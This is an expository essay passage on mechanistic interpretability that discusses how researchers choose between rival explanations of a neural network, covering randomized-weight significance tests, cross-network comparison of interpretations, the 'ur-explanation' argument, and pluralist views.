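Another way to reduce the number of explanations is to prefer simpler ones. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since it seems odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends weighing simplicity along with other virtues, including being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its score, which is the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. This test helps reject explanations with arbitrary parts, but several quite different explanations can pass it. Simplicity can also mislead. It favours the copying gate over OR, but we would need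 the intervention to find out which one the neuron resembles.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some were bound to give positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods often produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

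They propose running the same method on the trained network and on many copies with randomized weights. If B is the number of random copies, and m of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. The researchers used 20 random copies, so the lowest possible p was 1/21, or about 0.048. A single random copy that matched the trained network would raise p to 0.095, above the usual limit of 0.05.

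The test was also tried on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property off a network's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. A third experiment probed a small Pythia model for the locations of places, and the final layers passed. The test can therefore reject false discoveries without rejecting every result.

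Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar, and it doesn't help much with choosing between rivals, because two algorithms pass if both fit a trained network far better than they fit random ones. Random weights also don't always make an explanation false. In the XOR study, the researchers found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic function, so one of those explanations might be correct. It is more worrying when a method finds an algorithm in a network that can't do the task at all, as happened with the flexible translations that Sutter and colleagues trained.

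To choose between rivals, we need to compare the network with others that do the same task in a different way.

### Whether two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a method that makes comparisons of this kind. They begin by defining an η-faithful interpretation of a circuit, where η (eta) is the largest error we will accept. An algorithm qualifies if it meets two conditions:

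1. We can map the circuit's variables onto the algorithm's variables in a way that preserves their causal relationships.
2. For every input in the task, the algorithm's output differs from the circuit's by at most η.

In the theory, a circuit reproduces the network's output exactly. If a real circuit differs from the network by up to ε, and the algorithm differs from the circuit by up to η, then the algorithm could differ from the network by as much as ε + η.

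Every circuit has at least one interpretation that fits perfectly, namely the circuit itself. Sun and Toneva call this the trivial interpretation and admit that it isn't very useful. Other interpretations depend on how much detail we want to keep, so the definition doesn't determine a unique interpretation.

They therefore ask instead whether two networks share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what that interpretation is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement both. A vague interpretation has many implementations. At the extreme, if the interpretation is only "the network computes its output" and we permit every mapping, any circuit for the task implements it.

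Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. To compare two networks, they alter parts of each that lie outside its circuit, assuming this leaves the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's internal activity is more similar to that of its own altered version or to that of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activity into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be the closer match about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If a network's own altered version is always closer, the score is 0.

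They first tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The score can therefore reflect how much two algorithms differ, as well as whether they differ.

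On indirect object identification, earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit, while Pythia models of several sizes share another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This evidence is weaker, because models in the same family have similar designs and training data, which could make their activity alike even if their algorithms differed. The method also depends on having the right circuit. If the circuit leaves out heads that affect the answer, as the original one for GPT-2 small does, altering those heads may change the algorithm.

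Sun and Toneva mainly want to use the method to interpret a large network by studying a smaller one. But it could also help researchers choose between rival algorithms. For example, if they couldn't tell whether a trained network sorts or counts, they could build networks that do each and see which ones it resembles.

### The argument for a unique explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue that something deeper could decide between rival algorithms. They hold that a network that generalises well contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They call a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that the activity it implies at each layer matches the network's own.

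This standard is stricter than matching outputs, and stricter than the one Méloux and colleagues used to interpret neurons as logic gates. A logic-gate interpretation predicts only whether a neuron's activity will be above or below a threshold. If an explanation had to predict the activity itself, every explanation of the XOR neuron in the table would have to include all three levels, and the two readings would be the same. The best reason to believe in a unique explanation is that stricter tests often rule out rival explanations in this way.

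Ayonrinde and Jaburi support their view with a version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. They argue that networks' accurate predictions about new data would likewise be a miracle if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They also argue that it would be a miracle if a researcher's explanation correctly predicted a network's activity at every layer, including under interventions, without roughly matching the ur-explanation.

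The claim that the ur-explanation is unique appears only in the conclusion, and neither step supports it. The first step is about whether a network has captured something real, but two networks can capture the same thing with different algorithms, as the clock and pizza networks do.

The second step has a different problem. A successful explanation is evidence of truth only if false explanations rarely succeed. In the XOR network, 45,543 interpretations passed the test and at most one of them could be uniquely correct, so one picked at random would almost certainly be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can fairly reply that their own test is harder to pass. But they would need to show that only one explanation can pass it, and the no-miracles argument doesn't establish this.

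Making the test stricter also has a drawback. If an explanation had to match every activation exactly, only a complete description of the network would be sure to pass. That is Sun and Toneva's trivial interpretation, which is no shorter than what it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that people can understand, so they have to tolerate some mismatch. They accept that the right amount depends on what the explanation is for, and they endorse the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". They add that we also have to choose how to measure precision.

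Those who think a network has one true algorithm could say that there is one underlying explanation, which researchers approximate to different degrees. This is consistent, but two short explanations could approximate it equally well and still differ in their steps.

### Choosing the questions first

In the paper on dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues deny that a network has a single correct explanation. They treat an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Researchers have to choose which questions matter, what kinds of explanation to consider and how to measure a wrong answer. The best explanation, e, is then the one with the lowest average error:

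L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D is the chosen measure of error. If exactly one explanation has the lowest average error, the problem has a unique answer. If several tie, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report that uncertainty instead of publishing whichever explanation they found first.

Kirchhoff treats computational models of the brain as tools that are neither true nor false of it, but a surrogate still has to give the right answers, including answers about interventions. Researchers choose the questions, but the network then determines which explanation is best. The strongest argument for this view is that researchers already make such choices, for example when they pick a kind of ablation.

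A realist may worry that we could make almost any explanation beat its rivals by choosing questions that favor it. For example, "output the name that occurs once" does very well if we ask only about GPT-2 small's answers and never about its attention heads.

If we want to find out which algorithm the network runs, we have to ask what happens when we intervene on the algorithm's steps, and how the network behaves on inputs where the rival algorithms disagree. That goal determines much of what we should ask, but not how much error to accept.

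### Several true descriptions

Pluralists think we often don't have to choose between explanations. Williams and colleagues criticise the common idea that interpretability researchers should "carve" a network at its natural joints. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing may be a single step in an account of perception, but an account of the firing itself involves channels that let ions through the neuron's membrane. Both accounts describe real mechanisms, and which is more useful depends on what we want to know.

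This is convincing when one description adds detail to another. For example, the clock algorithm and the more general account based on the Chinese remainder theorem can both be true of the same network. Descriptions can also be compatible because each covers only part of the mechanism, as with the two accounts of group multiplication.

Pluralism helps less when two descriptions predict different results from the same intervention. Méloux and colleagues excluded differences of purpose and level from their search, so the rival explanations they found aren't just views of one mechanism at different levels. If two explanations place the same variable in different neurons, and each implies that the other neuron doesn't carry it, they can't both be right. Williams and colleagues judge explanations partly by how well they support intervention, so by their own standard they have reason to reject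 one that predicts interventions badly.

Some descriptions of the indirect object circuit are compatible, and others are rivals. "GPT-2 small usually outputs the name that occurs once" is compatible with "its S-Inhibition Heads mostly mark the place of the repeated name", because the first describes the result and the second describes part of how the network gets there. "It removes the repeated name" and "it avoids the place where the repeated name stands" are rivals because they predict different experimental results. If the network only removed names, reversing the name signal should have changed its preferred answer and reversing the place signal should have had no effect. If it only avoided places, the opposite should have happened. Wang and colleagues found that both signals matter, so neither description is right by itself.
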